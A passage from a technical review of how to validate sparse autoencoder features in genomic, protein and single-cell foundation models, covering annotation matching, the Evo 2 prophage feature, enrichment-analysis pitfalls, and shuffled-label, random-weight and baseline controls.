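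Factors other than length also matter. Zhou and colleagues used five methods that estimate how much each base contributes to a model's prediction, and measured how much the highest-scoring stretch overlapped the known binding site. For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, the median overlap was above 0.5. It was 0.2 to 0.4 for both GATA1 and MAX, although they had chosen MAX as an easy case. For SP1 and TBP, whose motifs resemble GC-rich and AT-rich background, most overlaps were close to zero.

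### Features that match binding sites

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* scored HyenaDNA features against predicted JASPAR sites on chromosome 14. The study trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on the model's third layer, using an L1 penalty. To reduce chance matches, it kept only sites that passed filters for motif frequency and *p*-value. It counted a feature as on at any base where its activation exceeded 0.15, and computed precision, recall and F1 base by base.

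The clearest matches were to single nucleotides. One feature, f/357, peaked at cytosines throughout a 500-base stretch. Such features had high precision but varying recall, and like amino acid detectors, they mostly reflect the input. The study also highlights features for three binding motifs, two for C2H2 zinc finger proteins and one for a MADS-box protein. It describes their precision as relatively high and their recall as variable, but gives the scores only as bars in a chart.

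The study reports no scores for shuffled labels, an untrained model or sequences of matched composition. These controls matter here because many C2H2 zinc finger proteins bind repeats, so a feature that detects a common repeat could match their motifs without representing binding.

Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, found that this kind of confusion is common. Ali trained TopK autoencoders on Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 and compared their features with motif matrices, which give the preference for each base at each position. Differences in GC content and repeats produced hundreds of spurious "transcription factor" features. Ali then compared sequences of matched composition and used measured binding to separate bound motifs from unbound ones. Finally, Ali removed individual features during the model's computation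 and measured how its predictions changed. For CTCF, GATA1 and REST, between 7 and 14 of the 15 features tested in each condition passed. Randomly chosen features and scrambled binding labels gave no detectable signal.

Another approach compares motifs with motifs instead of places with places. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* applied TopK autoencoders to early layers of Borzoi, which predicts gene activity and chromatin measurements from DNA. It extracted motifs associated with the features and looked them up in databases of known ones, finding hundreds of significant matches. This avoids counting chance occurrences along a chromosome. But a motif match still doesn't show whether the feature distinguishes bound copies from unbound ones, and related proteins often have nearly identical motifs. (In synthetic regulatory DNA with planted motifs, the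 right answer is known.)

Correlating features with measurements along the genome doesn't always work better. *Hidden State Genomics* tried this with all 24 layers of a Nucleotide Transformer model and found that the labels were inconsistent across layers. *Decode-gLM* (2025) had more success with the same family of models, identifying features for over 100 annotations. One feature detected an enhancer from cytomegalovirus, although the training data was meant to exclude viral genomes. The match was real and led to the discovery of contamination in the reference databases.

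### Matching Evo 2's features to annotations

Evo 2 was trained on genomes from all domains of life. The paper describing the model came out as a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, according to Arc Institute's project update, *Evo 2*. The company Goodfire worked with Arc on the model's features and described them in *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025). Goodfire trained autoencoders on several layers and concentrated on layer 26 of 32, whose features looked most biologically interesting on a first inspection. The autoencoders use BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of positions, so a base in a complex region can have more active features than one in a simple region.

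Goodfire reported features for coding sequences, exon–intron boundaries, transfer and ribosomal RNA genes, and prophages, which are viral genomes integrated into bacterial chromosomes. Other features corresponded to α-helices and β-sheets in the encoded proteins. Arc Institute also listed transcription factor binding sites.

The dictionary has 32,768 features, far too many to inspect by eye. A contrastive search narrows them down by running the model on sequences with and without an element and ranking the features by the difference in their mean activation:

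$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i(\text{with element}) - \bar f_i(\text{without element})$$

This kind of search finds any difference between the two sets, including GC content if the sets aren't matched for it. The top feature also needs to be tested on new sequences. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) searched bacterial genomes from chicken guts and human skin this way and found two features that were more active in genes for resistance to macrolide antibiotics than in other resistance genes. Because they selected and plotted the features on the same data, they call the two features candidates rather than validated features.

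Goodfire mostly presented its features through chosen examples. One shows a stretch of the *E. coli* genome with several transfer RNA genes and the gene *tufB*, where the helix and sheet features line up with the predicted protein structure. Goodfire also measured F1 by domain, following InterPLM, but the announcement omits the scores and the number of features that matched no annotation. The examples make it plausible that Evo 2 represents these elements, but they can't show how reliably a feature detects its element across genomes.

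This kind of selection is common. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that applied interpretability methods in genomics, and checked a sample of 100 by hand. Most of the papers reported only one to three successes, and nearly half relied on visual inspection.

Even a published F1 would need a chance level for comparison, because some elements are very common. About 88% of the *E. coli* genome codes for proteins, so a feature that is always on scores 0.94 for "coding sequence" by the formula 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the fraction of the genome that is coding. Introns are also very common in human DNA if the test sequences come from within genes. Exons are much rarer there, so an equally high score for them would be much stronger evidence that the feature detects them.

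*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports a broader test of Evo 2, with 55 evaluations against human genome annotations. Autoencoder features did better than the model's raw activations in 42 of them, and in 26 of those 42 the F1 was above 0.7. Features from intermediate layers did best, which suggests Goodfire's first impression of layer 26 may not hold for human annotations. Training the autoencoder on several species and on longer sequences also helped.

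### Testing the prophage feature on 80 genomes

The most thorough outside test of an Evo 2 feature concerns f/19746, the feature linked to prophages. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, ran it on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, in which experts had marked 386 prophages. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses the counts of true positives (*TP*), true negatives (*TN*), false positives (*FP*) and false negatives (*FN*):

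$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The MCC is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. A feature that is always on gets 0 by convention, however common the element is, so it can no longer score well on coding sequence.

The MCC falls as annotated bases become rarer, although Lindsey and colleagues call it robust to class imbalance. A feature that is on at 80% of annotated bases and 1% of the others has an MCC of 0.80 when the two groups are equal in size, 0.59 when there are 100 unannotated bases for each annotated one, and 0.33 when there are 500.

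Lindsey and colleagues found whole genomes much harder to classify than a balanced test set. A small neural network trained on Evo 2's activations to tell viral from bacterial DNA had an MCC of 0.944 on equal numbers of 2,000-base segments. When it scanned whole genomes, its MCC fell to 0.439. The drop is partly because viral DNA is rare in whole genomes, but the genomes also contained more difficult negatives, such as decayed prophages and other mobile DNA. Lindsey and colleagues then raised the MCC to 0.680 by rescaling the scores within each genome, smoothing them, merging nearby hits and dropping short ones.

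They applied the same clean-up to f/19746. In some genomes the feature was active on the prophages and quiet elsewhere. In others it had a noisy baseline or was active in scattered places unrelated to prophages. Its mean MCC was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for the classifier and 0.794 for geNomad, the best of the conventional prophage finders.

This is a respectable result for a single feature, since the classifier learned from labelled examples and the autoencoder did not. However, both scores depend on the clean-up, whose settings Lindsey and colleagues tuned for each model. If they tuned them on the same 80 genomes, both scores are somewhat too high.

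Gaps in the reference, by contrast, lower the scores, because a detector is marked wrong when it finds a viral region that was never annotated. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that at least two models had flagged outside the annotated prophages, and judged 22 of them likely to be viral and another 92 possibly viral.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest two reasons for the uneven performance. Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or it may represent prophages with several features, not just f/19746. If the second explanation is right, combining features should help in the genomes where f/19746 fails.

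Researchers should test a label based on a few genomes on many more before relying on it elsewhere. They should fix the activation threshold beforehand and choose genomes from distantly related species, since related prophages can make 80 genomes count for fewer than 80 independent tests. Reporting the score for each genome also helps, because a mean MCC of 0.636 could come from 80 genomes that all score about 0.64, or from a feature that scores 0.95 in about two thirds of them and 0 in the rest.

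## Testing features for enrichment in gene sets

Single-cell models take in genes, so their features have no residues or bases to line up with an annotation. Instead, a researcher can find the genes most closely tied to a feature and check whether many of them belong to the same Gene Ontology term or pathway. Biologists have used this method, called enrichment analysis, on gene lists since the early 2000s, and they have documented many ways it produces false matches, which can also occur with features.

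### From a feature to a list of genes

Some single-cell models keep an activation vector for each gene in a cell. Yanovsky (2026), in *Dissecting AIDO.Cell*, describes a thesis project on one of them, AIDO.Cell. A post from the project, *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), explains how a feature becomes a gene list. Yanovsky averaged the feature's activation on each gene over all cells and kept the genes with the highest averages. The number of genes to keep came from the participation ratio:

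$$\mathrm{PR}_i = \frac{\left(\sum_j F_{ij}^2\right)^2}{\sum_j F_{ij}^4}$$

Here *F*ᵢⱼ is the average activation of feature *i* on gene *j*. The ratio is 10 for a feature that is equally active on ten genes, but about 1.2 if the feature is ten times as active on one of them as on the other nine. The median was about 25 genes, but some features had a single gene and others had thousands.

Other models compress each cell into one vector, so their features are active in cells rather than on genes. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, used differential expression to get a gene list for each feature. Schuster compared predicted expression in the 1% of cells where the feature was most active with that in up to 1,000 cells where it was inactive, and kept genes that differed at least twofold with an adjusted *p*-value below 10⁻⁵. If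 no gene qualified, Schuster raised the *p*-value cut-off to 0.05 and dropped the twofold requirement.

Differential expression can pick up genes that have no influence on the feature. If a feature responds to three genes typical of B cells, it will be active in B cells, and hundreds of other B-cell genes will also differ between the two groups. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, therefore measured each gene's influence directly. They took a cell **x** in which the feature was strongly active and found the most similar cell **c** in which it was inactive. They then replaced the expression of one gene *g* in **x** with its value in **c** and recorded how much the activation fell:

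$$a_g = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{g \leftarrow \mathbf{c}})$$

They averaged this score, called an attribution, over the ten most active cells and three comparison cells for each. A gene that accompanies the feature without helping to activate it scores close to zero. But if either of two genes is enough to activate the feature, both also score close to zero, because replacing one at a time changes nothing.

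The same kind of test can be run on features of whole proteins, where the list would contain the proteins that most strongly activate the feature. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* links protein-level features of ESM-2 to Gene Ontology terms at every level of the hierarchy.

### Over-representation and rank-based tests

An over-representation test counts how many genes on the list belong to a gene set and compares the count with chance. Suppose the background has *N* genes, of which *K* belong to the term, and the feature's list has *n* genes, of which *k* belong to it. If the list were a random draw from the background, the expected overlap would be *nK*/*N*, and the probability of an overlap of at least *k* would be

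$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The result of the hypergeometric test, also known as the one-sided Fisher's exact test, depends heavily on the background, which is the set of genes the list is compared with. Suppose 10 of a feature's top 50 genes belong to a 200-gene immune term. If the background is all 20,000 or so human protein-coding genes, the expected overlap by chance is about 0.5 genes. But if the cells came from blood, the model may have seen only 2,000 genes, with 180 of them in the term because blood cells express many immune genes. With those 2,000 genes as the background, the expected overlap rises to 4.5, so the enrichment is much weaker.

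| Background | Genes in background | Genes in term | Expected overlap | Observed ÷ expected | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 20,000 | 200 | 0.5 | 20 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Genes the model saw | 2,000 | 180 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.011 |

The first result looks very strong, but the second would not be significant after correction for testing a thousand terms. Most of the apparent enrichment comes from using blood cells, so it is not evidence about the feature.

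Rank-based tests use the whole ranking of genes, so they don't need a cut-off for the list. *Pathway Analysis of Expression Data* outlines the best-known one, gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA). The researcher ranks the genes, for instance by how much their expression differs between two groups of samples, then keeps a running sum while going down the ranking. In the simplest version, with *N* genes in total and *K* in the set, each gene in the set adds 1/*K* and every other gene subtracts 1/(*N* − *K*). With ten genes and a set ranked first, second and fifth, the sum peaks at 0.71. The researcher then repeatedly shuffles the sample labels and ranks the genes again to see how high the peak gets by chance.

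GSEA can detect a modest shift across many genes that a top-50 list would miss. It suits differential expression and attribution, which give most genes a distinct score. It is less useful for sparse features like those of AIDO.Cell, because a feature active on 25 genes leaves thousands of other genes tied at zero, and their order is arbitrary.

### Choosing the background

Published studies often use an unsuitable background or don't describe the one they used. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) examined 235 enrichment analyses from 186 articles. Of the over-representation analyses, 95% used no appropriate background or didn't describe one, and only 8 of 197 described a suitable one. A later extension to 1,630 analyses found almost no link between an analysis's quality and the journal's rank or the article's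 citations.

The choice of background genes changes the results substantially. Wijesooriya and colleagues analysed seven gene-expression datasets twice, once with the genes detected in the experiment as background and once with the whole genome. On average, only 44% of the gene sets that were significant with either background were significant with both.

Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015), in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*, distinguish three sources of bias in enrichment analysis. A measuring technology covers some kinds of genes better than others, it detects some of the covered genes more reliably, and each tissue expresses its own specialised set of genes. They describe a study that compared muscle before and after bed rest and reported enrichment for metabolism and protein processing. Muscle expresses many genes with these functions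 anyway, so even a badly chosen gene list would have given a plausible result.

Stokes, Cen and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research*, measured how large the effect can be. They took all the genes that two RNA sequencing studies had detected in human muscle, whether or not their expression had changed, and compared them with the Reactome database. They found 415 "enriched" pathways in one study and 402 in the other. Random samples of a few hundred of these genes would reproduce some of the pathways each time.

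The same would happen with a meaningless feature in the blood-cell example. A random draw of 50 of the model's 2,000 input genes has a 47% chance of including at least five from the immune term. Testing an overlap of five against the whole genome gives a *p*-value of 0.00014.

Restricting the background to expressed genes removes much of this bias. Simillion, Liechti and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank*, compared brain tumours with healthy brain tissue. Four of the top ten terms concerned the brain in general when the background included every gene on the measuring chip, but only one did when it included just the expressed genes. Removing the same number of genes at random still left four, so the smaller background didn't cause the improvement.

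The background for a feature should contain only genes that could have made its list. That excludes genes outside the model's vocabulary and genes that the cells in the test don't express. It may also make sense to leave out genes on which no feature in the dictionary is active. A validation report should include the background list and name the database release, since gene sets change between releases. Only 18 of the 235 analyses in the survey gave a version for their gene sets.

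### Correcting for thousands of tests

Wijesooriya and colleagues found that 43% of analyses did not correct for multiple testing. In one of their datasets, 39% of the over-representation results that passed an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 failed after correction.

Testing many features makes the multiple-testing problem worse, because each feature needs its own set of tests. Schuster's 5,318 active features together matched 2,499 distinct terms, so there were at least 13 million feature-term pairs. Schuster recorded every term with a *p*-value below 0.01. With 2,499 valid tests per feature, chance alone would produce up to 25 such terms per feature on average.

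The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those called significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *i* for which

$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

All results up to that one count as significant. In the blood-cell example, if the corrected *p*-value of 0.011 were the smallest of 1,000, it would need to be below 0.00005.

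Correcting within each feature still leaves some false labels. If a feature has no real connection to any term, a 5% false discovery rate allows up to a 5% chance that at least one term will appear significant. In a dictionary of 5,120 meaningless features, about 256 could get a label. Correcting over all features and terms together better controls false labels across the whole dictionary.

### When genes are correlated

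Correction works only if the original *p*-values are valid, and often they aren't. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, point out that the hypergeometric formula treats genes as independent draws. But genes in the same pathway tend to have correlated expression, so when one is on the list, others usually are too. In their simulation, ignoring this correlation made *p*-values far too small.

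One of the scGPT features that Claye and colleagues studied has *SPRR1A*, *SPRR1B*, *SPRR2A* and *SPRR3* among its ten most influential genes. These four related genes are involved in forming the outer layer of the skin. An over-representation test would count them as four independent pieces of evidence for a skin term, although they may reflect a single signal.

A common adjustment multiplies the variance of the gene set's score by a variance inflation factor:

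$$\mathrm{VIF} = 1 + (m-1)\bar\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of genes in the set and ρ̄ is their average correlation. Even small correlations matter in large sets. In the second version of the blood-cell example, the overlap of 10 is about 2.8 standard deviations above the expected 4.5 if the genes are uncorrelated. An average correlation of 0.01 among the term's 180 genes reduces this to about 1.6, and 0.05 reduces it to 0.9. In an extreme case, *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* reports that 1,538 transcripts with an average correlation of 0.185 carried as much information as 5.4 independent ones.

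Adjusting for correlation can also remove true results. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* tested CAMERA, a correlation-adjusted method, on seven datasets in which standard GSEA had found both a true and a false gene set. CAMERA eliminated the false one in all seven datasets but missed the true one in two.

Goeman and Bühlmann also separate two null hypotheses that researchers often confuse. In a competitive test, the null hypothesis is that genes in the set are affected no more often than genes outside it. A self-contained test uses only the genes in the set, and its null hypothesis is that none of them is affected. They favour self-contained tests, partly because these are more powerful, but concede that almost every set may be significant when many genes are affected.

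A feature that is active only in B cells will be associated with thousands of genes, so a self-contained test would link it to most of the ontology. A competitive test is more useful for choosing a label, as long as it accounts for correlation between genes.

*Principal component gene set enrichment (PCGSE)* (Frost, Li and Moore, 2015) presents such a test for principal components, which, like features, come from unlabelled data. The test correlates each gene's expression with the component across samples, then compares the correlations inside a gene set with those outside it. To estimate what chance would produce, it either applies the variance inflation factor or shuffles the component's values among the samples and repeats the calculation. Shuffling preserves the correlations between genes.

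The same procedure would work for features that have one activation per cell, but it assumes that cells are independent, which is doubtful when thousands come from the same donor. Shuffling also removes the feature's link with every gene at once, so a low *p*-value may show only that the feature varies with cell type. Shuffling cells would not change AIDO.Cell's gene lists, because they come from averages over cells.

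### Overlapping and generic terms

Gene Ontology terms form a hierarchy, and a gene that belongs to a specific term also belongs to the broader terms above it. One real association can therefore make a chain of terms significant. Unrelated branches also share genes. In nine brain datasets, Simillion and colleagues initially found an average of 333 significant biological-process terms. Their method, SetRank, removes a term if it is no longer significant without the genes it shares with another term.

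Schuster's features had an average of 95.5 terms each, but this does not mean that each feature represents 95 concepts. Some broad terms, mostly for immune responses and signalling, appeared on more than 2,500 features, almost half of the active ones, so they can't distinguish one feature from another.

Large terms also reach significance more easily. With a list of 50 genes and a background of 2,000, an overlap of 35 with a generic term that includes 1,000 of the background genes is only 1.4 times the expected number, but its *p*-value is about 0.003. An overlap of 3 with a 20-gene term is six times the expected number, but its *p*-value is about 0.012. A threshold on the *p*-value alone would keep the generic term and might discard the specific one. Many researchers therefore limit the size of the gene sets. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain*, for example, uses only sets with 15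 to 500 measured genes.

Very small terms, by contrast, can miss significance even when a gene list includes most of their genes. Claye and colleagues report that the average biological process has only 3.6 genes among the 1,200 that scGPT takes as input. If a 25-gene list includes two of a term's three genes, the *p*-value is about 0.0012, which is too high to survive correction for testing a thousand terms.

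Having at least one significant term is a weak criterion for calling a feature interpretable. A feature can meet it with a generic term, a chance result or a few correlated genes, and testing more terms gives it more opportunities to do so. It is better to report, for every feature, the best term's size, its overlap with the feature's gene list and the ratio of observed to expected genes.

### How three feature studies compare

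The table shows how the three single-cell studies handle these problems.

| Problem | Schuster | *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* | Claye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | The model's 13,431 genes | Not stated | Genes in the model's input |
| Multiple tests | Calculated false discovery rates but kept terms at *p* < 0.01 | Corrected, *q* < 0.05 | No correction described |
| Correlated genes | No adjustment | No adjustment described | No adjustment described |
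| Overlapping terms | Kept all | Kept all | Kept only the top term |
| Generic terms | Limited sets to 20–500 genes | Measured how specific terms were | No size limit described |

Correlation between genes may be especially strong in Schuster's study. One of the models, multiDGD, predicts the expression of all 13,431 genes from 20 numbers, so many of the predictions must rise and fall together. Schuster found at least one term for 82% of this model's active features, but the uncorrected threshold and the correlated genes make that percentage hard to interpret.

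The AIDO.Cell project trained a TopK dictionary of 5,120 features on the model's 12th layer, using a small dataset of human blood cells. The workshop abstract, *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, reports that about 64% of features had a significant Gene Ontology term, compared with about 34% of the raw activations. *Sparse autoencoders for single cell models* reports 29% to 59% for the Geneformer and scGPT atlas, which used five databases.

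The gap between 64% and 34% is more informative than the 64% itself. If the background was the whole genome, using blood cells would have been enough to produce many immune labels for both neurons and features. The comparison would still be unfair if the gene lists differed in length. Neurons tend to respond to more genes than features do, so the participation ratio may have given them longer lists. A feature with a single gene is unlikely to get any significant term, however clear its meaning.

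*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* also measured how specific the terms were by their information content, which is usually the negative logarithm of the share of genes that have the term. A term covering 1% of genes scores 6.6 bits, and one covering 10% scores 3.3. The features' most specific terms scored higher than the neurons', but independent component analysis, an older method that doesn't use a sparse autoencoder, gave almost the same scores as the features.

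Yanovsky also grouped features that shared many of their top genes. The average overlap in Gene Ontology terms was 0.247 between features in the same group, compared with 0.018 between features in general. This result is partly circular because the terms come from the top genes, so features that share genes will usually share terms too.

Claye and colleagues ranked the model's input genes by attribution and ran GSEA on the ranking, which therefore excluded genes the model never saw. For each feature, they took the term with the highest enrichment score and called the match weak if its *p*-value was below 0.005 and strong if it was below 0.00005. Among 1,000 independent terms, about five would fall below the first threshold by chance, but an average of only 0.05 would fall below the second, so only the strong matches would be convincing without further correction. A shuffling test needs at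 least 20,000 shuffles to establish a *p*-value as low as 0.00005.

They also compared attribution with differential expression by replacing genes one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. The feature's activation fell faster when the ranking came from attribution, which suggests that differential expression does pick up genes the feature ignores. However, attribution had an advantage in this test because it ranks genes by the effect of the same kind of replacement.

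An immunologist provided a better check by examining 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which. The immunologist could interpret more of the features than the neurons, and GSEA also matched features to pathways more often than it matched neurons. Nearly half of the features had no interpretation by either method. Some of these may represent technical differences between samples. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports finding both such differences and biological signals in three single-cell models.

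When both methods gave a label, the expert's was sometimes much more specific. For the scGPT feature with the four *SPRR* genes, the expert and GSEA agreed on the maturation of skin cells. But for a feature in scVI, the other model in the study, GSEA gave "positive regulation of immune response", while the expert identified plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a rare type of immune cell. The biological-process terms used for GSEA describe what cells do rather than which type they are, so a feature for a cell type may get only a generic label. Sets of marker genes for known cell types would be a better test of such features.

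## Choosing controls and baselines

Each control rules out one alternative explanation for a feature's score. A feature that scores 0.8 for zinc fingers may detect zinc fingers, or its score may be the highest of thousands of candidates by chance. The feature may also reflect sequence patterns that even an untrained network would preserve, or it may detect only cysteines, which hold the zinc in most zinc fingers.

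### Shuffling annotations to measure chance

Comparing 10,240 features with 433 concepts gives 4,433,920 pairs. If one random pair in 100,000 passes the threshold for a match, about 44 pairs will pass by chance. Simon and Zou's two-stage procedure guards well against these chance matches because it confirms matches on held-out proteins. If chance matches occur independently in the two halves of the data, the expected number of pairs that pass twice is about 0.0004.

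A permutation null measures the chance level directly. The researcher shuffles the annotations *B* times and repeats the whole scoring procedure each time, including the choice of threshold. If *b* of the shuffles score at least as high as the real annotations, the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

Doing this separately for every pair of feature and concept is impractical. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each pair would need a *p*-value below 0.05 / 4,433,920, or about 10⁻⁸, which takes about 89 million shuffles. Recording only the best score for each concept in each shuffle takes much less computation. The researcher then compares each concept's real best score with its best scores from the shuffles, all picked from the same 10,240 features. The correction then only has to cover the 433 concepts, so about 8,700 shuffles are enough.

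The result of a shuffled-label control depends on how the researcher shuffles the labels. Moving each residue's label independently breaks up helices and domains, so the shuffled annotations no longer look like real ones. Sliding all the labels along the protein by the same random distance, with wraparound at the end, keeps each stretch intact. This tests whether a feature is active in the right place within a protein. Swapping labels between proteins of similar length tests whether it is active in the right proteins. A feature that is active throughout kinases could pass the swapping test and fail the sliding one.

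Simon and Zou used permutations to test whether a feature's activity clusters in space. For each of 100 proteins, they measured the mean activation within 6 Å of the feature's peak and compared it with the average of five random permutations, using a Bonferroni correction. But neighbours in the chain are also close in space, so a feature that is active over a short run of residues would pass this test however the protein folds. They partly accounted for this by comparing the effect with clustering along the sequence.

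Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, found that many positive results disappeared under stricter nulls. An automated system tested 141 hypotheses about how scGPT and Geneformer arrange genes in their activation spaces. One was that the genes form loops. Compared with embeddings whose entries had been shuffled, the loops were significant in 11 of 12 layers in lung tissue. None of 24 tests was significant under a stricter null that rewired the links between neighbouring genes but kept the number of links per gene. Of 111 hypotheses tallied, about 27 were positive under their main null, but fewer than 15 survived the most demanding null available.

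Kendiukhov's most useful null for single-cell features shuffles regulatory labels only among gene pairs with similar co-expression. Genes that are active together tend to lie close together in single-cell models whether or not one regulates the other, and an ordinary shuffle would make that closeness look like evidence of regulation.

A match can pass a permutation test and still be weak. Setlur and colleagues found that most features passed for backbone geometry, but few predicted it well.

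### Shuffling the model's weights

Shuffling a model's weights tests whether a match depends on anything the model learned, which permuting annotations can't show. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each weight matrix and bias of ESM-2 8M, which kept the distribution of weights but destroyed their arrangement. They trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model's activations and scored them in the same way. None of the features matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot, but hundreds were strongly associated with single amino acids.

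The amino acid features are not surprising. Suppose the activations entering a layer are a sparse combination of directions, **x** = **Dz**, where **z** is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix **W** gives

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z}$$

A linear map with random weights turns a sparse combination of directions into a combination of new directions with the same coefficients. A network with random weights can therefore pass on the identity of each residue in a form that an autoencoder can recover, although real networks also include nonlinear steps.

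Single amino acids probably explain few of the trained model's 2,548 matches, at least for the amino acids that the shuffled model's features covered. If detecting one of those amino acids were enough to score above 0.5 on a Swiss-Prot concept, the shuffled model's features should have matched that concept too.

The comparison was slightly uneven because Simon and Zou chose the best of 20 autoencoders per layer for the trained model and the best of six for the shuffled one. That is unlikely to explain a difference of 2,548 to zero, but it could matter if the results were closer.

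Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and got a much less reassuring result. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions: one with every weight redrawn at random, one with every weight redrawn except the trained word embeddings, and one saved before training began. In a fourth version, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding.

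One study scored features by how well a language model could describe them. The language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. For the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise version stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in smaller models.

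A different measure did separate them. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity over different tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token *t*. In bits, the entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Most features from the random models responded to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe but uninformative about what a model has learned. Autoencoders may still find something extra in trained models, and Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can fail to show it.

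Simon and Zou's control gave a clearer answer partly because proteins have only 20 common amino acids, while a language model has tens of thousands of tokens. A protein feature that responds to one amino acid is easy to recognise as trivial. Single-token features are harder to recognise as trivial in other biological models. Nucleotide Transformer reads DNA in blocks of six bases, so a single-token feature from a random version could look like a detector for a short binding motif. In a single-cell model, such a feature would represent one gene. A shuffled-weight control is more likely to produce false matches in these models, so it is more important to run one.

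### Neurons and principal components

Even if a match depends on the trained model, the dictionary may have contributed little to it. The usual comparison is with neurons, but Simon and Zou's test put neurons at a disadvantage. They rescaled each neuron to run from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest, then applied the same five thresholds as for features. If a neuron's values are spread evenly around zero, zero becomes 0.5 after rescaling, so the thresholds of 0 and 0.15 count the neuron as "on" almost everywhere. A neuron that signals a concept with strongly negative values can't match it at all. Testing each neuron in both directions and with finer thresholds would be fairer.

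Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are another baseline that takes little compute. In an atlas of Geneformer and scGPT features, Kendiukhov reports that 99.8% of features were "invisible" to singular value decomposition, a standard way to compute these components. If "invisible" means that a feature's direction was not close to any component, this is weak evidence for the dictionary. Random directions would also pass, because a space with 1,152 dimensions has at most 1,152 components and almost every direction is far from all of them. A better test is to score the components themselves against the annotations. On AIDO.Cell, independent component analysis did almost as well as the autoencoder on one such measure.

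A dictionary has more candidates than either baseline, so it has more chances to match each concept. Comparing it with an untrained dictionary of the same size and sparsity removes this advantage.

### The untrained dictionary and raw input in RumiFold

*RumiFold* includes an untrained dictionary and a baseline for the model's input. The study trained TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, on values from five layers of RumiFold. A feature received a label only if it predicted a Swiss-Prot concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did.

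| Dictionary trained on | Features labelled | Domains and motifs covered (of 179) | Binding sites covered (of 141) | Active sites covered (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ESMC input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold before Gene Ontology training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold after Gene Ontology training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Nothing (untrained dictionary) | 1.1% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

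The threshold for a label also came from untrained features, so the 1.1% is best read as the rule's error rate. If the same share of trained features got labels by chance, about one in twelve of RumiFold's labels would be false (1.1 / 13.7). Few studies make it possible to calculate this useful figure.

The raw input has more labelled features than RumiFold, partly because that input comes from ESMC, itself a large trained protein model. ESMC learns to predict hidden residues, which is easier if a model can tell which family a protein belongs to. Its output therefore separates families well, and most of its labelled features are family detectors. The list of concepts favours such features, since most of its entries describe whole proteins, not residues. RumiFold's internal values also have to represent the geometry of the fold, and no Swiss-Prot concept matches a feature for the distance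 between two strands.

RumiFold computes everything from the ESMC output, so it can't add information about the protein beyond what it learned in training. It can make some of that information easier to find, and the coverage figures suggest that it does. RumiFold has more features dedicated to particular sites, and most of this increase was present before it trained on Gene Ontology terms.

In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of claim on ESMFold, which folds proteins with a network called the trunk that reads the output of ESM-2. Adding the trunk's features to a classifier trained on ESM-2's last layer raised AUROC by 0.318 for predicting whether two residues touch and by 0.086 for predicting whether two neighbouring strands run in the same direction. Properties of single residues, such as whether they belong to a functional site, could already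 be predicted from ESM-2. A trunk feature that matches an active site may therefore reflect information the trunk received from ESM-2.

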